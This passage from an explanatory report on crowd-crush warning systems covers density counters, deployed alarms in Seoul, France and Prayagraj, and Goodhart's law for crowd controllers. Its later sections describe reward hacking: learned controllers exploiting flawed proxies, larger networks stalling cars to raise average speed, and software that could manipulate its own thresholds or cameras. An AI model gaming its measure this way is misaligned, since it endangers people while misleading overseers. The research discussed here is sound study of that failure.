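The study also tested a Kalman filter, a standard method for smoothing noisy tracks. The filter reduced one average error from 8.8 metres to 3.0, but increased another from 0.9 metres to 2.7 because it was slow to follow sudden turns. Even the filtered errors are far too large for measuring density within a metre of a person.

These results show how often position errors would change each alarm's output. Because the simulation included no harm, it cannot show which criterion predicts harm best. Cameras usually locate visible people much more precisely than GPS does, but they can miss people who are hidden.

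### What newer systems are trained to detect

Some systems do more than count people. *A Machine Learning Model for Crowd Density Classification in Hajj Video Frames* (2025) describes a model that sorts crowds into moderate, overcrowded and very dense, and alerts staff to the very dense ones. Its 87% accuracy measures how often it chooses the right category. Because the categories describe density, the model cannot learn to distinguish a harmful very dense crowd from a harmless one.

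Anomaly detectors are meant to flag anything unusual. *MS2CAST* (Safaei and Kazemi, 2026) trains a network on ordinary video only, so developers don't have to collect footage of rare events. The network predicts the next frame from four earlier ones, and a poor prediction counts as an anomaly. But a packed crowd that has almost stopped moving should be easy to predict, so people pinned in place could get a low anomaly score.

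The tests for such systems also have little to do with crushes. One of the three collections that Safaei and Kazemi used comes from the UCSD dataset, which the 2018 position-error study describes as showing sparse crowds with anomalies such as skaters, cyclists and carts. A high score on that collection shows that a detector can find such anomalies among pedestrians.

*VelocityNet* (AlGhamdi, Alharbi and colleagues, 2025) covers much denser crowds. The team, at the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority, used 15 videos from the Holy Mosque in Mecca. Their software finds heads, measures how fast each one moves, and classifies its speed as halt, slow, normal or fast. It counts movement outside the normal range as an anomaly.

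The team trained a separate model for high density, which it defines as congestion so severe that people cannot move freely. This model prevents false alarms when a packed crowd slows down, but it also treats being stuck as normal. The score uses speed without direction, so a person the crowd pushes backwards at a normal speed would not stand out.

Roy Choudhury and colleagues define an anomaly as a density more than 2.5 standard deviations from its average over the previous 30 minutes. This threshold adjusts to each place, but also to a growing danger. If density rises steadily after a quiet half hour, with little random variation, the alarm will sound at first but stop after about 13 minutes, even if density is still rising, because the rise has increased both the average and the standard deviation. The system's second alarm, based on a five-minute forecast, might still detect the danger.

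Other developers describe the danger in words. *Beyond Hazard Resemblance* (2026) compares video with written descriptions of hazards and of similar but harmless scenes, so it needs no training examples of its own. Unusually, its descriptions of crowd hazards include people being crushed. But they group crushes with panic, riots and people running in fear, and they require the danger to be visible. A festival audience in which people quietly struggle to breathe could match the harmless description better than the hazard description.

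Systems that detect pushing have a narrower target. *Human Activity Recognition Method for Moderate Violence Detection* (2026) describes a method for detecting one person shoving another. The method locates 17 points on each body, calculates joint angles and torso lean, and classifies the movement. This may work for a fight in an open space, but in a packed crowd other people hide most of those points.

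### Why developers use cheap labels

Heads are easy to label because they are visible. Photographs in the ShanghaiTech dataset contain 276 heads on average, and an annotator can mark them without knowing anything about crowd safety. Labelling danger would require knowing whether people could breathe or keep their balance, which a photograph rarely shows.

There are also few disasters to label. One fatal accident a month worldwide comes to about 120 in a decade, and many will have no clear footage from before the first injury. If one dense gathering in 10,000 became deadly, as in the earlier hypothetical, a random collection of 1,198 photographs of dense gatherings would probably include no deadly ones. A model trained on that collection could then score 100% by always answering "safe".

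Even ordinary dense crowds are scarce in research data. *Crowded Video Individual Counting Informed by Social Grouping and Spatial-Temporal Displacement Priors* (2026) notes that existing video collections for counting individuals consist mainly of short clips with sparse or moderate crowds. It adds 80 videos from 15 metro stations in Wuhan. *Dense Crowd Dynamics and Pedestrian Trajectories* presents one of the first comprehensive sets of field data on dense crowds, collected at the 2022 Festival of Lights in Lyon. The data include some statistics on contacts and pushes, which are more directly related to the danger than head positions are, but the density reached only four people per square metre.

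Labels for behaviour are harder to obtain than positions. *Trajeform* (2026) notes a lack of large datasets that pair people's movements with descriptions of what they were doing, and says many researchers use synthetic data instead.

Synthetic images can give a counter the dense examples it lacks. *Pix2Pix-Hybrid* (2026) explains that counters trained on existing photographs often fail on Hajj footage, and that game engines can produce crowd scenes with automatic labels at any chosen density. *CrowdH-Edit* (2026) generates artificial Hajj images for the same task. Training on such images may reduce undercounting, but the labels still describe only how many people are present.

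A simulation can also label danger, but only by rules its programmers already have. *On Multi-entity, Multivariate Quickest Change Point Detection* (2025) uses a simulated railway station in which an object appears and everyone immediately heads for the exit. The software labels this scene abnormal. A detector tuned to it would learn to recognise a crowd rushing rather than a crush.

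## What deployed systems raise alarms on, and how they have performed

Most cities and transport operators that use crowd-monitoring software at large events have it estimate density and alert a control room when the estimate passes a fixed value. Seoul, France and the Indian city of Prayagraj have run such systems in the past few years. Officials there have said much more about what the software looks for than about what it missed.

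### Seoul: an alarm at five to six people per square metre

For Halloween 2026, the Seoul government planned to monitor 14 nightlife districts with 361 cameras. When density reaches five to six people per square metre, software automatically alerts the command centres of the city, the police and the fire service (Lee, 2026, *AI, drones guard nightlife districts as Seoul ramps up Halloween safety measures*). A Korean news report adds that district offices also receive the alert and that the city classes this density as "serious" (김, 2026, *핼러윈 당일 '이태원로 전면 통제'…서울시, 인파 밀집 14곳 집중관리*). Seoul has 1,094 such cameras in total.

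The announced threshold of five to six people per square metre has no stated averaging area or minimum duration, although either can affect an alarm as much as the threshold. It is also high for a street where people are mostly walking, since Oberhagemann saw no more than 2.5 people per square metre in a slowly moving funfair crowd. An alarm set at five to six will therefore usually sound after walking has almost stopped.

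In a narrow street, an alarm at five people per square metre leaves little time to act. In the Itaewon alley, with the surplus of one person per second assumed earlier, the density would rise from five to seven in a little over five minutes, half the time that an alarm at three would give. Setting the alarm at six instead of five would lose more than two and a half of those minutes.

Yongsan, the district that includes Itaewon, has its own scheme. Asiae's *Yongsan District Implements Four-Stage Crowd Management for a Safe Halloween in Itaewon* (2025) describes the plan for Halloween 2025, which included 141 cameras at 45 locations. Staff in a joint situation room would grade congestion on four levels, using camera data, digital maps and the number of passengers getting off at the underground station. At the second level, they would ask people to keep to the right. At the third, they would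 separate the station's entrances and exits by direction. At the fourth, they would consider sending emergency texts, asking people to disperse and having trains skip the station.

Asiae gives an action for each level above the first but no density for any of them. The scheme has two advantages over a simple density alarm. The passenger counts measure part of the inflow before people reach the alleys, and 27 emergency bells let people in the crowd report trouble that a camera cannot detect.

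#### What happened at Halloween

For Halloween 2026, which fell on a Saturday, Yongsan expected 165,000 visitors over ten days, up from 130,000 in the previous year's plan, and raised its planned staffing from more than 1,300 to about 2,550, according to *Yongsan to deploy 2,550 personnel in Itaewon to prevent repeat of Halloween* (Jhoo, 2026). At 21:00 on Halloween, as many as 157,000 people were in Itaewon and Hongdae, another nightlife district. *Costumes, drug scare and tributes to victims mark Halloween weekend in Seoul* (Lim, 2026) reports that dense crowds slowed in places, but there were no major safety incidents. Police kept people moving and separated opposing streams with barricades.

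This is a good outcome, but it is hard to tell how much the cameras contributed. The city does not appear to have published how often they raised an alarm or how staff responded. It had planned to send 3,271 people to the 14 districts, about nine for every camera. Police were ready to restrict entry to dangerously dense areas and to send officers as soon as someone reported a crowd problem, according to The Korea Times' *Police to deploy 7,800 personnel nationwide for crowd safety during Halloween* (2026). In 2022, callers had reported the danger for hours, so responding faster to calls could matter as much as using better cameras.

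The most visible change in 2026 was that officials closed Itaewon's main road to traffic earlier. In 2025, they decided to close it at about 22:40, after checking how crowded it was. In 2026, they closed it at 18:00, before most visitors came, according to *"홍대 13만명·이태원 3만명 몰렸다"…핼러윈 밤 인파 집중에 지하철 무정차 통과* (김, 2026), by a different journalist with the same surname. The date and the forecast were enough to make this decision without a density alarm.

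According to the same report, it was much later, at 23:47, that trains began passing through Itaewon Station without stopping. The last train ran at 23:59, so the measure lasted only 12 minutes. Skipping a station prevents people from leaving by train as well as arriving, and late at night, when many people want to go home, it could reduce departures more than arrivals.

Seoul also estimates the number of people in each district from mobile phone signals. In Itaewon, the estimate was 30,000 to 32,000 at both 21:00 and midnight, so the district total is unlikely to have prompted the decision about the trains. The emergency text cited crowding around one street. On the night of the 2022 crush, phone data showed more than 38,000 visitors in the neighbourhood. The two areas may not match exactly, but if they are similar, the safe night had about four fifths as many people as the deadly one, which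 is a small difference on which to base an alarm.

### France: few false density alarms, but unknown misses

A French law of May 2023 allowed a trial of software that analyses security video in real time at sports, recreational and cultural events. The trial ran before, during and after the 2024 Paris Olympics and Paralympics. The law also created a committee to evaluate the trial, the Comité d'évaluation, which reported its findings in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes took part. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, which explains the interest in such software.

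The software could look for eight kinds of event: high density, crowd movement, people entering a forbidden area, travel in the wrong direction, abandoned objects, firearms, fires, and a person on the ground after a fall. Alerts went to trained video operators, who checked the picture before deciding whether to send anyone. An alert named the kind of event but did not mark it in the picture. The system used by the Paris police also made no sound, so somebody had to keep watching a separate screen.

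Each organisation chose its own density threshold, often a high one. The Comité d'évaluation gives the example of more than ten people at a density above five per square metre. The table shows results for the categories most relevant to crowds, with two others for comparison.

| Event | Paris police, Paralympics | RATP, Olympics | SNCF, Olympics |
|---|---|---|---|
| High density | 401 alerts, 42 false | 346 alerts, 41 false | 5 alerts, none false |
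| Crowd movement | 2 alerts, none false | No alerts | No alerts |
| Person on the ground | Dropped after set-up tests | Not tested | Not tested |
| Entry to a forbidden area | No figures | 1,546 alerts, 324 false | 714 alerts |
| Abandoned object | Not used | 193 alerts, 151 false | 270 alerts, 168 false |

The Comité d'évaluation calls the technical performance for density broadly satisfactory. This judgement rests mainly on *precision*, the share of alerts that are correct:

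precision = correct alerts / (correct alerts + false alerts)

For RATP, 305 of 346 density alerts (88%) were correct, meaning only that the density was above the threshold. The Comité d'évaluation distinguishes technical false alarms, in which the software makes a mistake, from operational ones, in which it correctly reports something that staff do not need to know. RATP considered only one of its density alerts operationally relevant.

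The number of alerts can also exceed the number of dense crowds. RATP set a minimum of 30 seconds between alerts for the same event in the same camera zone, so a crowd that stayed above the threshold for ten minutes could produce about 20 correct alerts.

#### What the figures leave out

A safety system also needs high *recall*, the share of real events that it detects:

recall = correct alerts / (correct alerts + missed events)

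The precision of RATP's software would have been 88% whether it missed five dense situations (98% recall) or 305 (50% recall). To measure recall, people would have had to watch the same video and record what the software missed. The Comité d'évaluation repeatedly asked for such checks on a sample, but only some organisations did them, and only occasionally. It would also have liked staff to stage events such as a fire or an intrusion to see whether the software raised an alert.

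SNCF did compare its alerts with its incident records. It found that none of the cameras set up for density could have detected the crowding problems on 30 July 2024 at the Gare de Lyon, one of the main stations in Paris, because of what they had in view. All five of the system's density alerts during the Olympics were correct, but it missed this crowd, and a check limited to the video from those cameras would not have counted the miss.

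Camera position caused other errors. The Paris police had placed some cameras so high that the software had trouble counting tightly packed people, while cameras too close to the crowd did not show whole bodies. The software worked better in enclosed spaces such as station corridors than in the open, and worse in the dark. Heavy rain at the start of the Olympics forced operators to temporarily switch off some cameras, because the suppliers had adjusted the software in good weather.

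#### Crowd movement and falls

The report is inconsistent about crowd movement. One passage lists it among the categories with broadly satisfactory performance, while the next section calls the results uncertain. The second judgement is better supported, because there were hardly any alerts to assess. RATP set the minimum speed so high that the software raised no crowd-movement alerts during the Olympics. RATP's only earlier alert of this kind came at a Taylor Swift concert. SNCF recorded two during the whole trial and gave an example of a false alert.

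The operators had trouble defining the event. They wanted to detect people suddenly gathering or scattering, but the software also flagged groups walking in the same direction without hurrying. Raising the minimum speed that triggers the alarm reduces such errors but makes the alarm useless for detecting a crush, in which people hardly move.

The software performed worst at detecting a person on the ground. During set-up, the Paris police found that it confused people with any object of similar size, which caused many false alarms. They therefore did not use this function at the events. In Cannes, the software classified a pavement as a fallen person, and it could not distinguish people who had fallen from those who had lain down on purpose. Wintics, the company that supplied the software in Paris, said these limits were known when it won the contract. The interior ministry had still considered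 the category worth testing.

#### What operators did with the alerts

Staff rarely went to the scene because of an alert, and never because of high density. The Paris police reported that 55 of their alerts during the Paralympics led the command room to take some action, but that only one alert during the trial, for an intrusion, led to an intervention on the ground. RATP judged 1,569 alerts from the Olympics correct and passed 14 of them to its command post.

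The Comité d'évaluation attributes the lack of interventions over crowd density to the alert thresholds, which operators had set to limit the number of alerts, and to the presence of far more police and staff than usual. It reasons that staff would have reacted to an abnormal density without help from software. That may be true in a station corridor with officers in it, but people near a dense crowd do not always recognise danger, and the onlookers above the Love Parade ramp did not.

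According to the report, the number of interventions is a poor measure of the software's value, because an operator who checks an alert and finds nothing wrong has also done something useful. Most of the RATP and SNCF staff consulted for the report wanted to keep the system, and RATP said it had halved its response time to alerts. When choosing stations for the software, SNCF left out those where nobody could respond quickly enough and those near the Stade de France, where plenty of staff were already present.

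The software was too sensitive at the 2024 Cannes film festival. It raised 37,194 alarms of all kinds, or about one every 28 seconds if it ran throughout the festival's 12 days. One officer at a time was on duty, day and night, and the operators processed 25,639 alarms. None required anyone to go to the scene. For later events, the city raised the thresholds to reduce the workload, and staff found the alerts more useful.

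#### Is the trial still legal?

The trial's original authorisation ended on 31 March 2025. In December 2025, a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, examined a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics that included an article extending the trial. Two members, Molac and Huwart (2025), tried to delete the article through *Amendement N° CL22*. They argued that the evaluation had been very mixed and that a renewal to the end of 2027 would make mass surveillance seem normal. Their amendment failed, and the Sénat, the upper house, adopted the final text of the law in February 2026. If that text kept the extension, the trial can continue until the end of 2027.

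### Prayagraj: alerts before a deadly crush

The Maha Kumbh Mela, a Hindu festival held every 12 years in Prayagraj, was expected to draw more than 400 million people over six weeks in early 2025. Before dawn on 29 January, nearly 40 people died in a crush near where the city's rivers meet. Context's *Did AI fail to prevent fatal stampede at India's Kumbh festival?* (2025) describes the festival's monitoring system and the argument that followed the deaths.

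The organisers had drones and about 2,760 cameras for a site of 4,000 hectares, an average of one camera per 1.4 hectares. The software estimated crowd numbers and alerted staff on the ground when there was a surge in any section. It also reported fires and people crossing barricades. Context does not give the threshold for a surge or the times of the alerts.

Critics blamed the organisers for failing to prevent the crush despite this technology. An anonymous senior administrative official replied that the cameras had sent "timely alerts on crowd surge from every junction" but that there were too few police to prevent a jam. An anonymous police official said that while officers rushed to the first crush, another began across the river, where few police were available.

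These statements are plausible, but both men worked for authorities that had promoted the technology and had to explain the deaths. The word "timely" also can't be checked without the times of the alerts. An alert an hour before the crush would support the official's account, but if it came two minutes before, more police might not have helped.

When the same alert comes "from every junction", the police can't use it to decide where to send help first. Suppose 50 junctions send the alert and the police have enough people in reserve to help at five. If nothing else distinguishes the junctions, there is a 10% chance that help will go to the one where people are about to die. If the signal had ranked the junctions by danger, the same reserve might have been enough. An apparent shortage of police can therefore be partly due to a poor choice of target quantity.

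The police official's account suggests that the police were short of officers. They knew where the second crush was but had few people to send. Better software would not have fixed the shortage, but it might have helped the police position officers earlier.

### Failure to detect and failure to respond

A warning system helps only if a camera covers the right place, the measured quantity crosses its threshold, somebody notices the alarm, and staff can act to reduce the danger. If people die, any of these steps may have failed, and each failure has a different remedy.

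| What went wrong | What records would show | Example or possible example |
|---|---|---|
| No camera covered the place | Crowding outside the areas set up for detection | Gare de Lyon, 2024 |
| The target quantity missed the danger | People in trouble on video, with the reading below the threshold | A slow crush under RATP's speed rule |
| Nobody noticed the alarm | An alert in the log that nobody opened | Cannes, where more than 11,000 alarms went unprocessed |
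| Staff could not act | An alert that somebody read, but nobody free to send | Prayagraj, according to officials |
| The action made things worse | A change in the crowd after staff intervened | Love Parade, where people built up behind police cordons |

The first two rows show failures to detect and the others show failures to respond, but each kind can cause the other. If software raises thousands of useless alarms, operators may ignore the one that matters. If operators cannot cope with the alarms they get, managers may raise the alarm threshold, and the software may then fail to detect a real danger.

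To judge the system at Prayagraj, investigators would need a record of every alert, with its time, place and density estimate, and of police movements, both for the fatal junction and for junctions where nothing happened. If the fatal junction stood out from the others well before the crush, the main failure was in the response. If all the junctions looked alike, the choice of what to measure was part of the problem, even if every alert was correct. Amit Kumar, the police officer who ran the control centre, told Context that after the festival the authorities would see where the software had been right and wrong.

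### What is easy to detect is what gets deployed

The deployed systems use a narrow range of target quantities, even though they serve very different crowds.

| System | Target quantity | Threshold | Who receives the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, 2026 | Local density | 5–6 people per m² | City, district, police and fire control rooms |
| France, density | Local density in a chosen zone | Set by each operator, for example over 5 per m² with more than 10 people | Video operators |
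| France, crowd movement | Speed of a group | Set by each operator, often very high | Video operators |
| Prayagraj, 2025 | Surge in crowd numbers in a section | Not reported | Staff on the ground |

None of these alarms is triggered by contact force or collective oscillation. The French rule for crowd movement was based on high speed rather than the irregular movement that velocity variance measures. The French category for people on the ground was the closest to the hazard, but the Paris police dropped it before the Games.

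The French trial shows how a system's alarm categories are chosen. The ministry did not require suppliers to detect firearms because it knew the technology was weak, and Wintics chose not to offer it. After the contract was signed, the operators decided which of the remaining categories to keep, and how sensitive to make them, based on false alarms. The resulting system worked best at detecting people who crossed a line or walked the wrong way. SNCF received 989 alerts during the Olympics, and only five were about density.

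A high threshold can also reflect how many alerts the staff can handle more than how much danger people are in. The French operators chose high values partly to avoid disturbing their video staff, so the rule of five people per square metre may not be purely a safety limit, even though the same number appears in crowd guidance.

Density alarms are still practical because staff and organisers understand density figures, and a city that waited for a better signal would have no automated warning in the meantime. But a correct density alert does not prove that the system can recognise danger.

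### The case for a crude alarm

A simple alarm that staff act on early may save more people than an accurate one that comes late. As a rough guide,

share of crushes prevented = share detected × share in which staff act in time × share in which the action works

A crude hypothetical density alarm detects 80% of developing crushes an hour ahead, and staff can act in time in three quarters of those cases. A more refined alarm detects 95%, but only four minutes ahead, and staff can act in time in a fifth of those cases. If the action always works, the crude alarm prevents 60% of the crushes and the refined one 19%. The refined alarm would prevent more crushes than the crude one only if it came earlier or if staff could respond within minutes.

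The crude alarm will also cause more false alarms, but these matter less if the response disrupts little. Asking people to keep to the right is a minor inconvenience, even on a hundred nights when nothing would have happened. Evacuating a square or stopping trains is much more disruptive, so staff need better evidence before doing so. The strength of Yongsan's four levels is that they allow small measures early and keep the disruptive ones for severe congestion.

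Seoul's decision to close the road at 18:00 fits this argument, since it gave people more space hours before any density alarm was likely to sound. But early action can also go wrong, as opening a roadway to pedestrians in Itaewon may have done in 2022. The city's 2026 plan also included one-way lanes in narrow alleys, and police separated opposing streams. The extra space may have been safe only because of those measures.

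## What happens when a system optimises a correlated quantity

When staff or software respond to a reading by closing a gate or moving a barrier, they change the crowd and may also change the relationship between the reading and the hazard. A proxy can therefore predict danger well for years and fail soon after a system starts to control it. As the economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019).

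### A forecourt and an unwatched lane

At a hypothetical venue, visitors walk up a lane of 200 m², pass a gate and wait in a forecourt of 600 m² before going inside. Cameras cover the forecourt but not the lane. On a busy evening, 2,400 people stand in the forecourt and 400 in the lane. An automated controller sets the width of the gate, and its only objective is to keep the forecourt at or below three people per square metre.

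Suppose four people per second arrive in the lane and four per second leave the forecourt for the building. The controller narrows the gate so that only two per second get through. The forecourt now loses two people per second and the lane gains two. After five minutes, 600 more people are in the lane, the number in the forecourt has fallen to its limit, and the controller lets four per second through again to keep it there.

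| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forecourt | 2,400 people, 4 per m² | 1,800 people, 3 per m² |
| Lane | 400 people, 2 per m² | 1,000 people, 5 per m² |
| Excess over the limit in the forecourt | 1 per m² | 0 |
| Average density of both areas together | 3.5 per m² | 3.5 per m² |
| Likely densest spot, at twice the area's average | 8 per m², in the forecourt | 10 per m², in the lane |

All 2,800 people are still there, even though the problem is solved by the controller's own measure. Of these, 1,000 now stand out of view of the cameras at five people per square metre, Still's upper limit for standing areas. Some of them are probably packed more tightly. In a simulation of a crowd behind a closed gate, *A macroscopic pedestrian model with variable maximal density* (2024) found the highest density next to the gate.

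Data from earlier evenings would not have revealed the problem. While the gate stayed open, the forecourt and the lane filled together whenever many people arrived, so density in one was a reasonable proxy for density in the other. The controller reversed that relationship by emptying one area into the other.

A camera in the lane would help, but no gate setting could make both areas safe. With 2,800 people on 800 m², the best the controller can do is 3.5 people per square metre in each. If its objective covered both areas, it would fail to meet the limit, and staff would know from that failure that they had to stop or redirect at least 400 people before they reached the lane.

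Traffic engineers have the same problem when they protect a city centre by holding cars at its edge. *Multi-gated perimeter flow control for monocentric cities* (2024) calculated how to do this for an overfull centre. Long queues built up on the approach roads, some up to the maximum allowed, and the controller then had to let more cars in. *Perimeter Control with Heterogeneous Metering Rates for Cordon Signals* (2023) deducts a point from the controller's score for every approach road that reaches a critical occupancy. A crowd controller could use a similar penalty for approach areas, but the penalty should grow with density. A fixed penalty would be the same for a lane at eight people per square metre as for a lane at five.

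### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the relationship between a proxy and a goal.

In the *regressional* form, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the error. Suppose software directs visitors to whichever of 50 areas has the lowest camera reading. All 50 actually have four people per square metre, but the readings have random errors with a standard deviation of one person per square metre. The lowest reading will be about 1.75 on average, so the software will send people to an area more than twice as full as it seems. With real cameras the result could be worse, because they tend to undercount most where people are packed.

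The damage depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors have only a very weak effect. But if very large errors are common enough, the highest values of the proxy go with lower values of the goal. Crowd counts may have such errors. For the counter examined in *Counting in the 2020s*, the standard deviation of the errors was about four times what a normal distribution would give, so a few enormous errors must have accounted for most of the spread.

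*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional form is just the unavoidable error of any imperfect measure, and that Goodhart's law should refer to unexpected failures. The distinction matters to operators because averaging readings or adding a second camera can reduce random error but does little about the other three forms.

In the *extremal* form, optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, counting models trained mostly on sparse scenes can miss most of the people in a packed one. Crowds can also behave differently in these conditions. A controller trained only on loose crowds would learn that admitting more people gets more people through, but on Weidmann's curve this stops being true above about two people per square metre.

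In the *causal* form, the action breaks the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who chooses windmill sites from measured wind speeds, then builds so many windmills that they slow the wind. In a crowd, a controller might lower a reading without lowering the force on anyone. Barriers that hold a packed crowd almost still would bring the crowd-pressure index close to zero, but the contact force might stay the same or rise. The forecourt is also a causal case, because the controller's gate turned a positive correlation into a negative one.

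In the *adversarial* form, people with their own goals change what the measure means, even if they intend no harm. Suppose 100 situations in a season need a response, and a city pays its software supplier a bonus if at least 90% of alerts are correct. At a threshold of five people per square metre, the software issues 200 alerts, of which 90 are about situations that need a response, so 45% are correct. At a threshold of seven, it issues 50 alerts, of which 45 (90%) are correct. The supplier raises the threshold and gets its bonus, but missed situations rise from 10 to 55.

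Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of perverse incentive a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Operators can have a similar incentive to set a high threshold, because it means less work for them.

The software could also manipulate the measure itself. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described this as plausible for future AI systems but unlikely in the models tested. Software that can change its own thresholds or turn its own cameras has much more opportunity to do this than software that can only move a gate.

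### What learned crowd controllers are rewarded for

Some researchers use reinforcement learning to train software that controls crowds. The software tries actions in a simulation, receives a number called the reward after each one, and learns to choose actions that increase it. The reward formula therefore determines what the software learns to do.

Alolyan, Wang and Alonayzan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Crowd Flow Control Using Dynamic Barriers*, started from a picture of a crowd and built a simulation with the same layout and starting positions. Their software shifts and rotates pairs of barriers. Its reward is

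r = −[λₛ × S + λᵥ × (1 − v̄/v_max)]

Here S is the share of people who have stopped, v̄ is the average speed, v_max is the desired maximum speed, and the weights λₛ and λᵥ add up to one. The formula has no term for density, contact force or flow regulation, even though the barriers are meant to regulate the flow.

| Barriers | Share of people stopped | Average speed (relative) | People through per second |
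|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 10.4% | 0.89 | 4.6 |
| Learned layout | 7.2% | 0.94 | 5.1 |
| All closed | 64.2% | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| All open | 3.5% | 1.00 | 5.4 |

The learned layout beats the original on all three measures, but opening every barrier beats both. Opening them all has the highest average reward of the four layouts, whatever the weights, although Alolyan and colleagues point out that it would defeat the purpose of having barriers. The learned layout may still regulate the crowd to some extent, but the stated reward doesn't require this, and a more powerful optimiser might get closer to removing the barriers altogether.

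The reward is also an average over everyone. If 35 of 700 people were pinned against a barrier while the rest walked freely, 5% would have stopped, which is better than the learned layout's 7.2%. But people waiting calmly in a queue would lower the reward. The team trained the software with 100 to 700 simulated people and ran it with 1,500, but has not tested it on a real crowd.

Other rewards leave out the hazard in different ways. In *An effective control of large systems of active particles* (2025), evacuation software receives 15 to 25 points for each person who reaches the exit zone, with more for early arrivals, and loses one point per time step. These points don't depend on whether the crowd crushes the person on the way through the door.

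*A Mobile Data-Driven Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2023) describes a train-rescheduling system that penalises overcrowded stations. But the penalty is zero until the number of passengers in a station passes a threshold, so it is the same for a half-empty station as for one just below the limit. A count for the whole station also doesn't show whether people are spread out or packed onto one staircase.

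In 2018, Jiang and colleagues developed software that sets how many passengers may enter metro stations during each period. According to *Optimal congestion control strategies for near-capacity urban metros* (2020), the software measures safety by the number of people waiting on the platform and how often passengers are stranded. The review *A Bibliometric Analysis and Review on Reinforcement Learning for Transportation Applications* (2022) reports that the software reduced the number of stranded passengers and relieved congestion at certain stations. However, the platform count excludes people waiting in the street outside, so moving the queue there lowers the count, as in the forecourt example.

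Gate controllers don't have to learn anything to have this problem. Mai, Duives and Hoogendoorn (2026), in *PedNStream*, present a simulator for pedestrian streets with two simple controllers. One narrows a gate by a fixed step whenever local density exceeds a threshold and widens it otherwise, much like the controller in the forecourt. The other compares densities on both sides:

change in gate width = K × (density upstream − density downstream)

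K sets the strength of the response, and the simulator limits the size of each step. With this rule, the gate in the forecourt example would stop narrowing once both areas reached 3.5 people per square metre. The rule avoids hiding a crowd in the lane only if somebody measures the density there.

In a simulation of the Dutch city of Delft, seven gates around a busy area improved flow and walking speed on a path through that area. Mai and colleagues evaluated the gates only on that path, so the result does not show whether people elsewhere had to wait longer or stand closer together. The Delft test was mainly meant to show that controllers work with the simulator. In another of the simulator's tests, narrowing a gate to half a metre for 45 minutes created a queue that spread back into two more streets.

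### Why better optimisation can do more harm

A more capable controller is better at optimising its proxy, including at exploiting the proxy's flaws. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained software on nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings. In one, the software drove some of the cars joining a motorway. The true goal was mainly to keep journeys short, but one proxy rewarded high average speed instead.

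Small neural networks learned to merge with little disruption, but larger ones learned to stop their cars on the slip road and never merge. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but average journey time also rose because the people in the stopped cars were stuck. The change was sudden, so results from weaker controllers would have given little warning of it.

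Pan and colleagues also tested a proxy that measured speed only near the merge, and it failed in the same way. They call this an error of scope and give the example of a city that monitors only its motorways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. True performance dropped for five of the nine proxies. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so a high correlation doesn't make a proxy safe to optimise.

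Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain in *Correlated Proxies* that people choose a proxy because it correlates with the true goal in the situations they know, such as ordinary traffic. A controller that optimises the proxy creates new situations, where the correlation may not hold. They call it reward hacking if the true goal ends up worse than under ordinary control. To prevent this, they propose penalising the controller for creating situations that differ from the ordinary ones. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood sugar control and a chatbot, this penalty prevented reward hacking, and the controller still improved on ordinary control.

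Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume the worst true goal that fits the known correlation. They prove that

gain in the true goal ≥ r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

Here r is the correlation under ordinary control and p is the gain in the proxy. Both gains are in standard deviations. The term χ² measures how much the new situations differ from the ordinary ones, and is zero if they don't differ.

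Suppose a lane is packed 1% of the time under ordinary control, and a gate controller raises this to 10% while the relative frequencies of all other conditions stay the same. Then χ² is about 0.82. If the proxy improves by half a standard deviation and r is 0.8, the guaranteed gain is −0.05, so the crowd could be slightly worse off. If r is 0.9, the guaranteed gain is +0.12.

If the lane was never packed under ordinary control, the formula gives no guarantee, because the earlier data put no limit on how bad a packed lane could be. Applying the formula to crowds would also mean guessing the value of r, because nobody has measured the correlation between density and danger.

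Another option is to correct the proxy during training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this with feedback and proves, under its assumptions, that optimising the repaired reward does at least as well as ordinary control. For a crowd controller, somebody would have to supply feedback about danger, which they could not judge from a density map alone.

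### How successful responses erase the evidence

Suppose a density alarm sounds on 100 evenings, and staff respond every time. Ten of those evenings would otherwise have ended in injuries, and the response prevents injuries on nine of them. The records then show 100 alarms and one evening with injuries.

A useless alarm could leave the same records if only one of the 100 evenings was ever dangerous and the response made no difference. The injury figures alone therefore cannot show whether the alarm prevents nine accidents in ten or none.

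Retraining the software on its own history is therefore risky. If developers label an evening as dangerous only when someone was hurt, 99 of the 100 alarms will look false. The retrained model will raise the alarm less often, and some of the accidents that staff used to prevent will happen.

If developers instead label every evening with an alarm as dangerous, the new model will learn to imitate the old one. It could match the old alarm in every test and still miss the same dangers. If a crowd was pinned in place without triggering the alarm, developers would label it safe unless somebody was injured and they heard about it. Each round of retraining would then seem to confirm that density was the right quantity to measure.

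Camera placement can reinforce this. If a city adds cameras where alarms have sounded before, it will record more crowding there and less in places like the unwatched lane. Policing software has a similar problem, because it predicts recorded crime, which partly reflects how closely the police watch each group.

### A measured case from health care

The best-measured example of a poorly chosen target is software that American hospitals use to select patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The extra care is for people with complex health needs, but the software predicts how much a patient will cost. Sicker patients usually cost more, and cost data are easy to get from insurance claims.

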